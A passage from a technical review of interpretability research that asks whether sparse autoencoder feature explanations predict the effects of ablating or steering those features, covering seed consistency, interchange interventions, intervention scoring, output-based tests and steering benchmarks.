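Li developed the test on the second setting, so the results from the other three are the ones to judge it by. Almost no controls passed. When Li shuffled the counterparts among the sampled features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so true counterparts agree far more than chance would explain.

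Halving the number of features at layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the share of passing pairs from 41% to 70%. Moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%, but depth may not be the only reason, because the autoencoders there had an average of 552 features active at each position, compared with 76 in the half-width autoencoders at layer 11.

Similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. At layer 6, 512 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both their decoder and encoder directions, and 208 of them failed. The same error, computed at the edited layer instead of at the output, shows how this can happen. It equals

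$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two features' activations agree across image patches, and r is the relative size of those activations. Suppose that two features have nearly the same direction (c = 0.95) and equally large activations (r = 1), but are often active on different patches (ρ = 0.7). The error is then 0.67, far above the limit. This cheaper calculation wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23–34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three main settings.

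A single counterpart might also fail because the second autoencoder has split the feature into several. Li tested this by fitting a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features to the first feature's contribution. At layer 11 with half width, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852. Many features apparently have no equivalent in the other autoencoder, even as a combination of its features.

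These results come from image encoders and small autoencoders trained on 4,000 images, so the percentages may not apply to language models. But the results show that a researcher can find a real effect by ablating a feature, then fail to find it again after retraining the autoencoder with another seed.

### One feature in different contexts

An average logit drop can hide differences between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of autoencoder with about 65,000 features each.

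The researchers first looked for features involved in tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word from an earlier sequence, applying a made-up rule or translating a word. For each task, they kept features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts, both overall and within most groups of similar prompts. This left between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and autoencoder. They then zero-ablated all the features in each set at once at the last position of the prompt, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly before the ablation.

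Removing the sets of features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, each time by more than the average drop across 20 matched control sets. In a task where the model must find certain words in a list and give the label assigned to them, removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing the controls left it at 94%. These results are much stronger evidence that the models use the features than the tiny logit drops for most single-token features, but they apply to each set as a whole, not to each feature in it.

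The results also depended on the type of autoencoder, even with the same model and layer. On the same labelling task, removing 25 features from a standard ReLU autoencoder left accuracy at 77%. The choice of autoencoder doesn't change how the model performs the task, so the difference must come from how the autoencoders divide up the state or from which features were selected.

Hoang and colleagues then removed features one at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. For each feature, they calculated the average cosine similarity between every pair of these changes. A value near 1 means removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction each time. In this part of the study, the runs with and without the feature both used the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the missing reconstruction error did not count as an effect of the feature.

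Only three of the 239 features selected for the prompt-based tasks, counting a feature once for each task, had a single shared direction. Another 74 had effects too spread out to summarise, and 159 fitted none of the predefined patterns. This is to be expected, because a feature can be useful in every prompt without promoting the same token each time. For example, a feature that helps the model copy words should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

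Hoang and colleagues tested features selected for their role in connecting cities with countries. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had effects that shared a single direction, although features for facts should be more consistent than other features. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% had effects that varied within a few dimensions or showed a weaker pattern of that kind.

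Some of the inconsistency may be noise. The calculation ignores the size of each change, so a negligible effect in one prompt counts as much as a large one in another, and the researchers excluded only effects that were numerically zero. They also chose the cut-offs for each pattern, and many features fitted none of the patterns. The results therefore suggest that a single fixed effect is unusual, but they don't reliably show how many features have one.

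A claim that a model uses a feature should therefore specify the layer, the kind of text, the output measured and the autoencoder. Effects naturally vary with layer and text, because a model does different things at different depths and on different prompts. Variation between autoencoders is a bigger problem for the claim, because an autoencoder's seed and sparsity setting are not properties of the model. If an effect disappears when someone retrains the autoencoder, the original ablation still showed that the model was sensitive to that edit, but it gives much less reason to think that the feature corresponds to a distinct part of the model's computation.

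## How can an intervention test the wording of an explanation?

An ordinary ablation doesn't use the explanation, so shuffling the explanations of all the single-token features in the previous section would leave every logit drop unchanged. To test the wording, a researcher has to use it to make a falsifiable prediction about the output, then change the feature and see whether the prediction holds.

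### Swapping values between prompts

Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 for individual neurons, before most of the work on autoencoder features. They audited explanations that GPT-4 had written of neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL for the simulation study by Bills and colleagues. Only about 1,700 of the roughly 300,000 explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of those.

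The researchers first tested whether each explanation predicted when its neuron was active. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. On average, 64% of these examples activated the neuron, a precision of 0.64. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation. Only half of it did, a recall of 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

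These are poor results for explanations with such high simulation scores. But each simulation score came from only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

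The second test was an intervention. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

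This is called an *interchange intervention*. It is a stricter test than ablation because the explanation has to predict the new answer. The model must answer every unedited prompt correctly, so that a failure points to a flaw in the explanation rather than a limit of the model's ability.

The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. Because many neurons had similar explanations, Huang and colleagues grouped them under broad concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. They ranked the neurons by how confidently the explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the values of a growing share of the neurons, starting from the top. For comparison, they also swapped the values of neurons chosen at random and of neurons whose activations best matched the relevant tokens.

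Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except on numbers, where they beat random choice but did far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. The tasks could detect an effect, since swapping all the neurons changed the answers as expected. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching activations accounted for 80% of that effect. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough. They also found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts named in their explanations.

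That doesn't prove the explanations are false as descriptions of activations, because the swap can test more than an explanation covers. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on every year and zero on everything else. "Years" would be a perfect explanation, but swapping the neuron's value between 2000 and 2023 would replace 4 with 4, because the activation indicates that a year is present, not which year it is. A swap with a prompt that contains "college" instead of a year would be a fairer test of this neuron. The same applies to an autoencoder feature that is equally active on both prompts.

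Some explanations are also too vague to yield a prediction. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations in the full set contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that when technical decisions depend on explanations, it might be better to write them in a formal language, such as a programming language.

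### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues test the wording differently, by asking whether text written under an intervention makes the explanation more plausible. Their *intervention score* is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt and $z$ is the explanation.
- $i$ is text that the model writes after the prompt while the researchers steer the feature.
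- $g$ is text that it writes after the same prompt without steering.
- $p(z \mid i)$ is the probability that the scorer gives to the words of the explanation after reading $i$, and $p(z \mid g)$ is the same for $g$.

The researchers give the scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". They then measure the probability that the scorer assigns to the explanation as the next words.

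The output feature described earlier makes Gemma 2 9b write words related to reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6. The feature is active where a word about reputation is likely to come next. An explanation of where that happens would have to specify what makes the word likely, which could mean reproducing much of the model's own computation. The feature's effect on the output, however, can be described in one word. Suppose the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.0001 after ordinary text and 0.002 after steered text (these numbers are invented). The steered text makes the explanation 20 times as likely, which contributes log 20, or about 3, to the average.

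The subtraction prevents a common word from scoring well merely because it is common. "Numbers" may be likely after any passage, but it earns a positive score only if steering makes it more likely. However, the subtraction also means that the score may not penalise words unrelated to the effect. If the explanation were "reputation and freshwater fish", the words "freshwater fish" would be about equally unlikely after either text, so including them would barely change the score.

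### Why the strength has to be equal

A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same output whatever the prompt. The effect is then trivially easy to describe, so a high score would reveal little about the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only at equal strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's ordinary and steered predictions:

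$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the ordinary prediction for the next token and $p_I$ is the prediction under the intervention. For each feature, a search adjusts the steering coefficient until σ is within about 10% of a target. The coefficient has to differ between features because some directions change the output far more than others.

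For each feature, they collected 40 prompts from text on which the feature is active, with equal numbers from each fifth of its activation range. They cut off each prompt at the first token that activates the feature. They gave ten prompts to the explainer and used the other 30 for scoring. After each scoring prompt, Gemma 2 9b generated up to eight tokens with steering and up to eight without.

For each of its ten prompts, the explainer, also Llama 3.1 8B, saw the tokens whose probabilities rose most under the intervention, but no generated text. In one solved example, the probability of "4" rises by 0.11 and that of "10" by 0.04 after the prompt "Given 4x is less than 10,". The sample answer for this prompt and two similar ones is "numbers".

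Paulo and colleagues used two baselines. The first was an autoencoder with 131,072 random directions, which shows how well the effects of arbitrary directions can be described. The second kept the real features but shuffled their explanations, which shows whether the score depends on the wording. Real features with their own explanations scored higher than both baselines, and their advantage over random directions was larger for stronger interventions.

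Average scores were low in early layers and rose in later ones, probably because later features are closer to the output. The effects of the random directions remained hard to describe even in late layers, so being close to the output is not enough for a high score.

The shuffled baseline is good evidence that the scorer responds to the wording, but it is an easy comparison because "reputation" only has to fit better than the explanation of an unrelated feature. A harder test would use the explanation of a similar feature, such as one that promotes words for fame.

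Intervention scores also don't apply to the explanations scored by fuzzing, because Paulo and colleagues wrote a separate set of explanations for each test. They found a slight negative correlation between the two scores across features, but comparing wordings requires running both tests on the same explanation.

### The same explanation in two tests

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, did this for about 12,000 features and neurons in four models. They compared three sources of evidence for the explainer:

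- *Activating text*. The explainer reads passages that strongly activate the feature, as in the standard pipeline.
- *Vocabulary projection*. The researchers apply the logit lens to the decoder direction and give the explainer the 50 tokens that it promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most.
- *Token change*. They clamp the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts, average the change in every token's logit, and give the explainer the tokens that changed most.

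Vocabulary projection requires only a matrix multiplication, and token change requires running the model on a few prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for Gemma 2 2B, either method takes two to three orders of magnitude less computation than collecting activating text.

In the *input-based test*, a language model reads the explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers take the highest activation in each sentence. The explanation passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five sentences than for the other five. If none of the ten sentences activates the feature, it fails.

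For the *output-based test*, the model under study continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens with the feature clamped at each of four values, which gives 12 texts. The researchers produce two more sets of 12 by clamping two random features instead. A judge, GPT-4o mini, receives the explanation and all three sets and picks the set that fits the explanation, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

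Explanations based on activating text generally scored better on the input-based test, while those based on vocabulary projection or token change generally scored better on the output-based test, often by large margins. An explanation of when a feature is active therefore often poorly predicts the effect of amplifying it.

The pattern has exceptions, as the table shows for three of the settings. The figures are percentages of explanations that passed, with margins of error up to about 3 points. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately, and some autoencoders decompose its output instead of the running state h.

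| Evidence given to the explainer | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input | Output | GPT-2 small, state: input | Output | GPT-2 small, MLP: input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Activating text | 56 | 50 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 34 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20 | 48 | 24 | 43 | 6 | 38 |
| Token change | 25 | 53 | 25 | 43 | 6 | 37 |
| Activating text and token change | 66 | 49 | 59 | 47 | 51 | 40 |

In GPT-2's state, the three single sources did about equally well on the output-based test. In its MLP, explanations from activating text did no better than chance.

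Combining sources usually helped. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single source by 6–10 percentage points on both tests. The gain on the input-based test is more surprising, because the added evidence is about the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer explanation gives the sentence writer more words to use, only one of which has to activate the feature. The gain may partly reflect this scoring rule. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked better for the input-based test, while concatenating separately written explanations worked best for the output-based test.

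Some features need both descriptions. For example, one feature is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Neither description suggests the other, but together they point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked by hand 100 features of Gemma 2 2B whose explanations had passed both tests. In 41 cases, activating text and vocabulary projection led to similar explanations. In 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23, vocabulary projection gave a more general version of the same idea. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

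Vocabulary projection can also explain a feature with no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data, and wrote new prompts using the tokens and explanations that the output methods produced for them. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the state and 9% of those in the MLP. This is a useful way to find activating text, but it only weakly supports the explanations, since each feature had about 1,600 chances to activate and a single activation was enough. Most successes came from a prompt with just one sampled token after the start marker, and only 12% of the features that activated responded to a sentence written by a language model.

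### Why the output-based test is noisy

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their output-based test is fairly noisy and use large samples to compensate. The best methods passed about 66% of the time for features in the state and 45–50% for those in the MLP. If we assume that the judge either recognises the effect or guesses among the three sets, these rates imply that it recognised the effect for about half of the features in the state and about a fifth of those in the MLP. A single pass or failure is therefore weak evidence about an explanation, though averages over thousands of features can distinguish the methods.

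The choice of clamping values probably adds noise. Two of the four values are negative, so half of the texts come from pushing the feature in the opposite direction. An explanation that correctly names what the feature promotes may not fit those texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not separate promoted concepts from suppressed ones, which they describe as a simplification.

The test also favours effects that are easy to name with single words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods depend on the model's vocabulary and may work poorly for some features, such as those that track position in a text. They also found that explanations based on output or combined evidence were sensitive to the explainer's prompt, so a poor result could be due more to the prompt than to the evidence.

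### Predicting the token from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, run the intervention test without a scorer. In place of a written explanation, they use the logit lens to list the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". They then ablate the feature and measure the logit of the top token.

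Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens account for most of its influence. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 meet all three criteria, although the share depends on the cut-offs they chose. Llama 3 70B's judgments of whether the top five tokens had one coherent meaning matched the criteria about 90% of the time or more. Agreement is probably lower for borderline features, because the sample included only features that met all three criteria or none.

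The ablation covered a sample of 100 semantic features in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature was ablated on the prompt that activates it most strongly, cut off where the activation peaks. Its matched control was a feature from the same layer that met none of the criteria, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction of similar length. In every layer, ablating the semantic feature changed the target's logit more than ablating its control in 88–100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8–7.1 for semantic features and no more than 0.13 for controls.

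These controls are better than those of Cho and colleagues in one respect, because ablating them removes something. But matching the length of the decoder direction does not match the size of the edit, which also depends on the activation. The semantic feature is at its peak activation, while the control only has to be active, so ablating the control may subtract much less. Ablating the semantic features also changed the whole prediction far more, with a median KL divergence of 0.02–0.38 compared with at most 0.005 for controls, as we would expect if the edits differed in size.

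The choice of token also favours the tested feature, because Liu and Deng pick the token that the feature's direction promotes most, and the control has no particular connection with that token. As with single-token features, some of the difference follows from the arithmetic, especially in late layers. They also report the absolute size of the change in the logit, so a rise would count as much as the predicted fall. The result is good evidence that the list identifies tokens the feature affects, but a signed measurement would better test whether the feature promotes them.

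Most features do not meet the criteria, and some of those have effects that no list of output tokens would reveal. Liu and Deng identified features whose directions should influence attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from one position to another. In every comparison, ablating these features changed the next layer's attention more than ablating matched controls did, by a median factor of at least 9. A feature with this role might determine which earlier word the model takes information from while promoting a different token in each text, so a one-phrase explanation of its output would not describe its role.

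The method also works poorly in the early layers of Llama, where almost no decoder directions promote a coherent set of tokens. Encoder directions are more informative there, but they describe what activates a feature, which ablation does not test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that vocabulary projection described effects less well in early layers, where intervention scores were low too. Early features can still have effects, as the ablations in the previous section showed.

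More recent work gives the explainer evidence about both a feature's inputs and its effects from the start. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about a million features on the output of mixture-of-experts layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. These layers send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts, and the researchers used the features' explanations to work out what each expert does. GPT-5.5 wrote each explanation from activating passages and the feature's effects on the logits. One feature is active only on the "<=" operator in binary search code, and its explanation is "Binary search loop condition", which includes a link to binary search that the operator alone would not have revealed. But a reader still can't tell from the phrase whether the feature recognises such a condition, helps the model write the rest of it, or both. Even with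 better evidence for the explainer, the explanation has to state the two claims separately to remove this ambiguity.

### What a scorer can recognise in a few words

Intervention scoring and the output-based test both depend on a language model recognising a feature's effect in short pieces of text. Eight tokens, or about six words of English, may be enough to notice a word like "reputation", but not to notice that the model's output has become more formal or is building towards a different conclusion.

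The KL divergence gives a rough idea of how little evidence there is. It measures how strongly, on average, one ordinary token favours the ordinary prediction over the steered one. At a divergence of 0.25 per token, the lower of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two targets, eight ordinary tokens would on average give odds of about 7 to 1 ($e^{8 \times 0.25} \approx 7.4$) that the text was unsteered. Those odds assume a reader who knows both sets of probabilities exactly, whereas a scorer has only an explanation to compare with the text. Averaging over 30 prompts, or showing a judge 12 texts at once, partly makes up for the weak evidence, but it doesn't help with an effect that takes a paragraph to appear.

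Two effects with equal KL divergence can also differ in how easy they are to see. One feature might only make the word "reputation" more likely, while another slightly changes the probabilities of many commas and conjunctions. The second feature's explanation could score low even if it were correct. Stronger steering would make its effect easier to see, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that doubling their KL targets to 0.5 and 1 made the text more degenerate and left the results about the same.

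A low score is therefore ambiguous, like a low fuzzing score, because either the explanation or the scorer may be wrong. A high score can be misleading when the same model writes and scores the explanations, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Paulo and colleagues' intervention experiments and GPT-4o mini did for Gur-Arieh and colleagues. If a model tends to associate certain tokens with a certain phrase, it may write that phrase as the explanation and later accept it for the same reason. Using an unrelated model as the scorer would reduce this risk.

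Researchers could also give the scorer the changes in token probabilities instead of generated text. This would remove the randomness of sampling and reveal small changes that eight generated tokens might not show. But it would only cover the next token, so it would be even worse at detecting effects that build up over several sentences.

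## When do fuzzing scores and causal tests agree?

Paulo and colleagues plotted fuzzing scores against intervention scores for features of Gemma 2 9B. They expected some features to score poorly on fuzzing because their effects are simpler than the text that activates them, as with the feature that promotes words about reputation. At layer 32 they found a slight negative correlation between the two scores. Early layers showed little correlation because nearly all the intervention scores were small. Layer 41, the model's last layer, also showed little correlation, but the reason is less clear.

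The two scores were for separate explanations of each feature, so the result does not show that the same explanation passes fuzzing and fails the causal test. Suppose a feature's fuzzing explanation is "words for going back", with a score of 0.9, and its intervention explanation is "prepositions", with a score near zero. Nobody has tested whether "words for going back" describes the effect of the intervention, and it might score higher than "prepositions" on the causal test.

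The comparison shows that features with easily described inputs don't tend to have easily described effects at layer 32. The correlation is weak, though, so many features could still have inputs and effects that are both easy to describe. The negative sign makes some sense for a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, which is also where the reputation feature comes from.

### Input scores and output scores

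Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured a related contrast without written explanations. For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most, then computed two scores from the list.

The *input score* is based on what activates the feature. Arad and colleagues took up to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature, found the token in each where it was most active, and computed the share of these tokens that were on the list.

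The *output score* describes what the feature does. They amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compared the next-token prediction with the ordinary one:

$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{ordinary}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token that is at all likely. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list.

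Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B are extreme cases in which one score is high and the other is zero or close to it. A layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with the "hair" feature made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Similar steering with the "primary" feature produced no mention of "primary".

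This doesn't show that fuzzing and causal tests rarely agree, because the input score is not a substitute for fuzzing. The input score is high only if the tokens that activate a feature are also the ones its direction promotes, so a feature can have an input score of zero and still have an explanation that does well on fuzzing. For example, the apostrophe feature from the first section would probably get a low input score because it promotes "s", even though "apostrophes" describes most of its inputs.

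The output score can also miss a feature's effect on the output. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over. The feature seems to mark the current word as "primary", and the model then predicts what usually follows. The output score was close to zero because "school" was not among the tokens it covered.

The same pattern appears in the few features that score highly on both. One in layer 18 is active on "contact", but steering with it makes the model write "lenses". Another is active on "mission", but steering produces "statement". "Lenses" and "statement" are on their features' lists, but lower down than the activating words. Arad and colleagues confirmed the pattern by measuring how often pairs of words occur together in web text, and found that the words such features produced were likely neighbours of their top-ranked token.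 Despite the two high scores, "the word contact" would therefore be a good description of what activates the layer 18 feature but a poor description of its effect.

### Does filtering by output score improve steering?

Arad and colleagues also tested whether the output score identifies features that are useful for steering. They generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many tokens in each came from the feature's list. The average was 0.5–0.6 per text for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random did not change the average. Among features from later layers alone, filtering by output score still raised the average from about 0.8 to 1.1–1.4, so discarding early layers doesn't fully explain the improvement.

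Some of this gain follows from the method, since the output score and the count of generated tokens use the same list. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a single low rating makes it low.

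| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, no filter, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 20, the improvement is nearly threefold over the benchmark's published result and 1.9-fold over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs. At layer 31, it is 1.2-fold over their unfiltered runs. They suggest that the two baselines may differ because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered averages also seem to exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods had to handle all the concepts. Even so, measuring a feature's effect once clearly helps predict whether steering with it will work.

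### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole autoencoders instead of individual features. They trained 30 autoencoders on a middle layer of each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity. An autoencoder's interpretability score was a language model's average accuracy at a form of detection, using explanations to predict which passages activate a feature. Its steering score was the average AxBench score of 100 of its features.

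*Kendall's coefficient* measures how closely the rankings by interpretability and by steering agree. It is the share of autoencoder pairs where the more interpretable one also steers better, minus the share where it steers worse. Over all 90 autoencoders, it was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there are no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

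The coefficient was 0.46 for Qwen, 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, though the Gemma 2 2B result could be due to chance. It also varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among the autoencoders with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520. The 0.54 figure is more relevant to the features in earlier sections, since Paulo and colleagues used autoencoders with fewer than 60 active features. But each sparsity group contains only 15 autoencoders from three models, so differences between the models may account for some of the variation.

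A positive correlation between autoencoders also doesn't show which features within an autoencoder are good for steering. A better-trained autoencoder could have both clearer features and more effective ones, even if they are not the same features. This may be why Wang and colleagues found a positive relation while Paulo and colleagues found a slightly negative one.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. This measure doesn't depend on an explanation or on which tokens change. Steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 without selection to 0.29–0.40, compared with 0.23–0.29 when selecting by output score. They kept the subset that steered best for each autoencoder, so these gains may be somewhat inflated.

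After this selection, an autoencoder's interpretability no longer predicted how much its steering improved (Kendall's coefficient was −0.07, with an interval that included zero). Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and steering widens among the most effective features, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the interpretability score was still for the whole autoencoder rather than the selected features. The improvement was also measured as a percentage, which favours autoencoders with low initial steering scores. A rise of 0.20 is a 200% gain from 0.10 but only a 100% gain from 0.20.

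### Choosing features by their activations

People who steer a model towards a behaviour often combine many features. They collect examples with and without the behaviour, rank features by how much their activations differ between the two sets, and choose the highest-ranked ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four versions of this ranking on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The tasks included making text more positive and less toxic.

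If the ranking ordered features by how effective they are, replacing the lower-ranked half of the top 100 should make steering worse. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with a random draw from ranks 51 to 150. Across 32 draws, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100. This shows that the ranking isn't optimal, but it is a weak finding. On average, half of each draw came from the features it replaced, and with 32 draws, some could do better by chance. Adding more features, up to 1,500, did not steadily improve steering and sometimes made it worse.

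Liu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to *feature splitting*, where an autoencoder divides one concept among several features with similar decoder directions. For example, one feature might be active on most cheerful text and a similar one only on cheerful restaurant reviews. The second would rank low because it is rarely active, but steering with it would push the state in nearly the same direction. When Liu and colleagues added such similar features to the selection, success rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, typically about one.

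These gains are small compared with those from ranking features by activation. On Llama, choosing features by the difference in their average activation raised the success rate for reducing toxicity from 63% to 81%, and adding neighbours raised it to 85%. Activation statistics therefore find useful steering features but miss some of the best ones. None of these studies tested whether explanations with high fuzzing scores lead to better steering than those with low scores.

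### Why activations can leave the effect undetermined

Guo and colleagues proved that this kind of evidence can be insufficient in principle. Let F be the function by which the later layers turn an internal state h into an output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Ordinary text gives the value of F only at the states it produces. An intervention moves the state by some edit Δ, and its approximate effect, averaged over prompts, is

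$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\big]$$

This is the size of the edit times the slope of F in the edit's direction. The question is whether the states and outputs from ordinary runs determine that slope.

A small example shows why they may not. Suppose h has two entries that are equal on all natural text, so the states are pairs such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5). If the output equals the second entry, raising the first entry by 1 has no effect. If the output equals the first entry, the same edit raises it by 1. The two models are indistinguishable in ordinary runs. In fact, any output of the form

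$$F(h) = h_2 + c\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

gives the same results on natural text, because the bracket is always zero there. Raising the first entry by 1 then changes the output by c, which can be any positive or negative number.

The general result has three conditions:

1. The average edit must lie partly outside the space spanned by the differences between natural states. In the example, these differences all point along (1, 1), and the edit (1, 0) does not.
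2. The range of functions considered possible must be broad enough. If it includes a function, it must also include that function plus any linear one. Someone who knew enough about the later layers to rule out the alternatives could escape the result.
3. The functions must be smooth, and the relevant averages must be finite.

When these conditions hold, no statistic based only on natural states and outputs can determine the effect's size or even its sign. This limit applies to correlations, differences between averages, and trained probes.

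How often the first condition holds depends on the data. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most 11 similar prompts, so the differences between the prompts' states span at most 10 dimensions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that span. Across millions of varied passages, natural states might well differ in every direction, and the theorem would then not apply to the edit in this form. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a small span in a sample doesn't imply a small span in all natural text.

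The theorem also applies only to one type of evidence. Anyone with access to the weights can still find the missing slope by computing the gradient of F.

### How far off are predictions from activations?

Guo and colleagues compared gradient predictions with those of a simple probe on four models. The probe was a fitted straight line relating the output to how far the state at the last position pointed along a feature's direction. Its slope was usually far too steep. For features chosen by their importance in ordinary runs, the gradient estimate was typically 3–5% as large as the probe's slope.

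They also separated the probe's error into three sources. The output may depend nonlinearly on the feature, so a line fitted across prompts has the wrong slope at any one of them. Other parts of the state may vary with the feature and cause the change in output, as in the example with two equal entries. An ablation also removes different amounts of the feature on different prompts, and the model may be most sensitive where the feature is strongest.

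When ablating a single feature had any effect, the probe predicted the sign of that effect correctly in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for the gradient. The probe did worse than chance because it reads only the last position, so it predicts no change when a feature is active only earlier in the prompt. Guo and colleagues counted every such prediction as wrong. Among 548 combinations of feature and task with a noticeable gradient estimate, 213 involved a feature that was never active at the last position.

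A probe that averages over all positions is a fairer comparison. It almost never predicted zero, but its predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate in 16–54% of cases. The gap is therefore real, but smaller than in the headline comparison.

In the "Turkish" example described earlier, ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability of the right answer much more than ablating the one ranked first. The difference was smaller on two similar prompts. Ablating the lower-ranked feature raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon, and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the answer's probability by less than 0.004 every time, and none of these ablations changed the model's top prediction.

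Rankings based on ordinary runs can still be useful. FDFI, the method that produced the ranking in this example, accounts for how features depend on each other. Guo and colleagues used several methods to choose sets of up to ten features and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen with gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was uncertain and could be zero.

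### Does the result extend to fuzzing?

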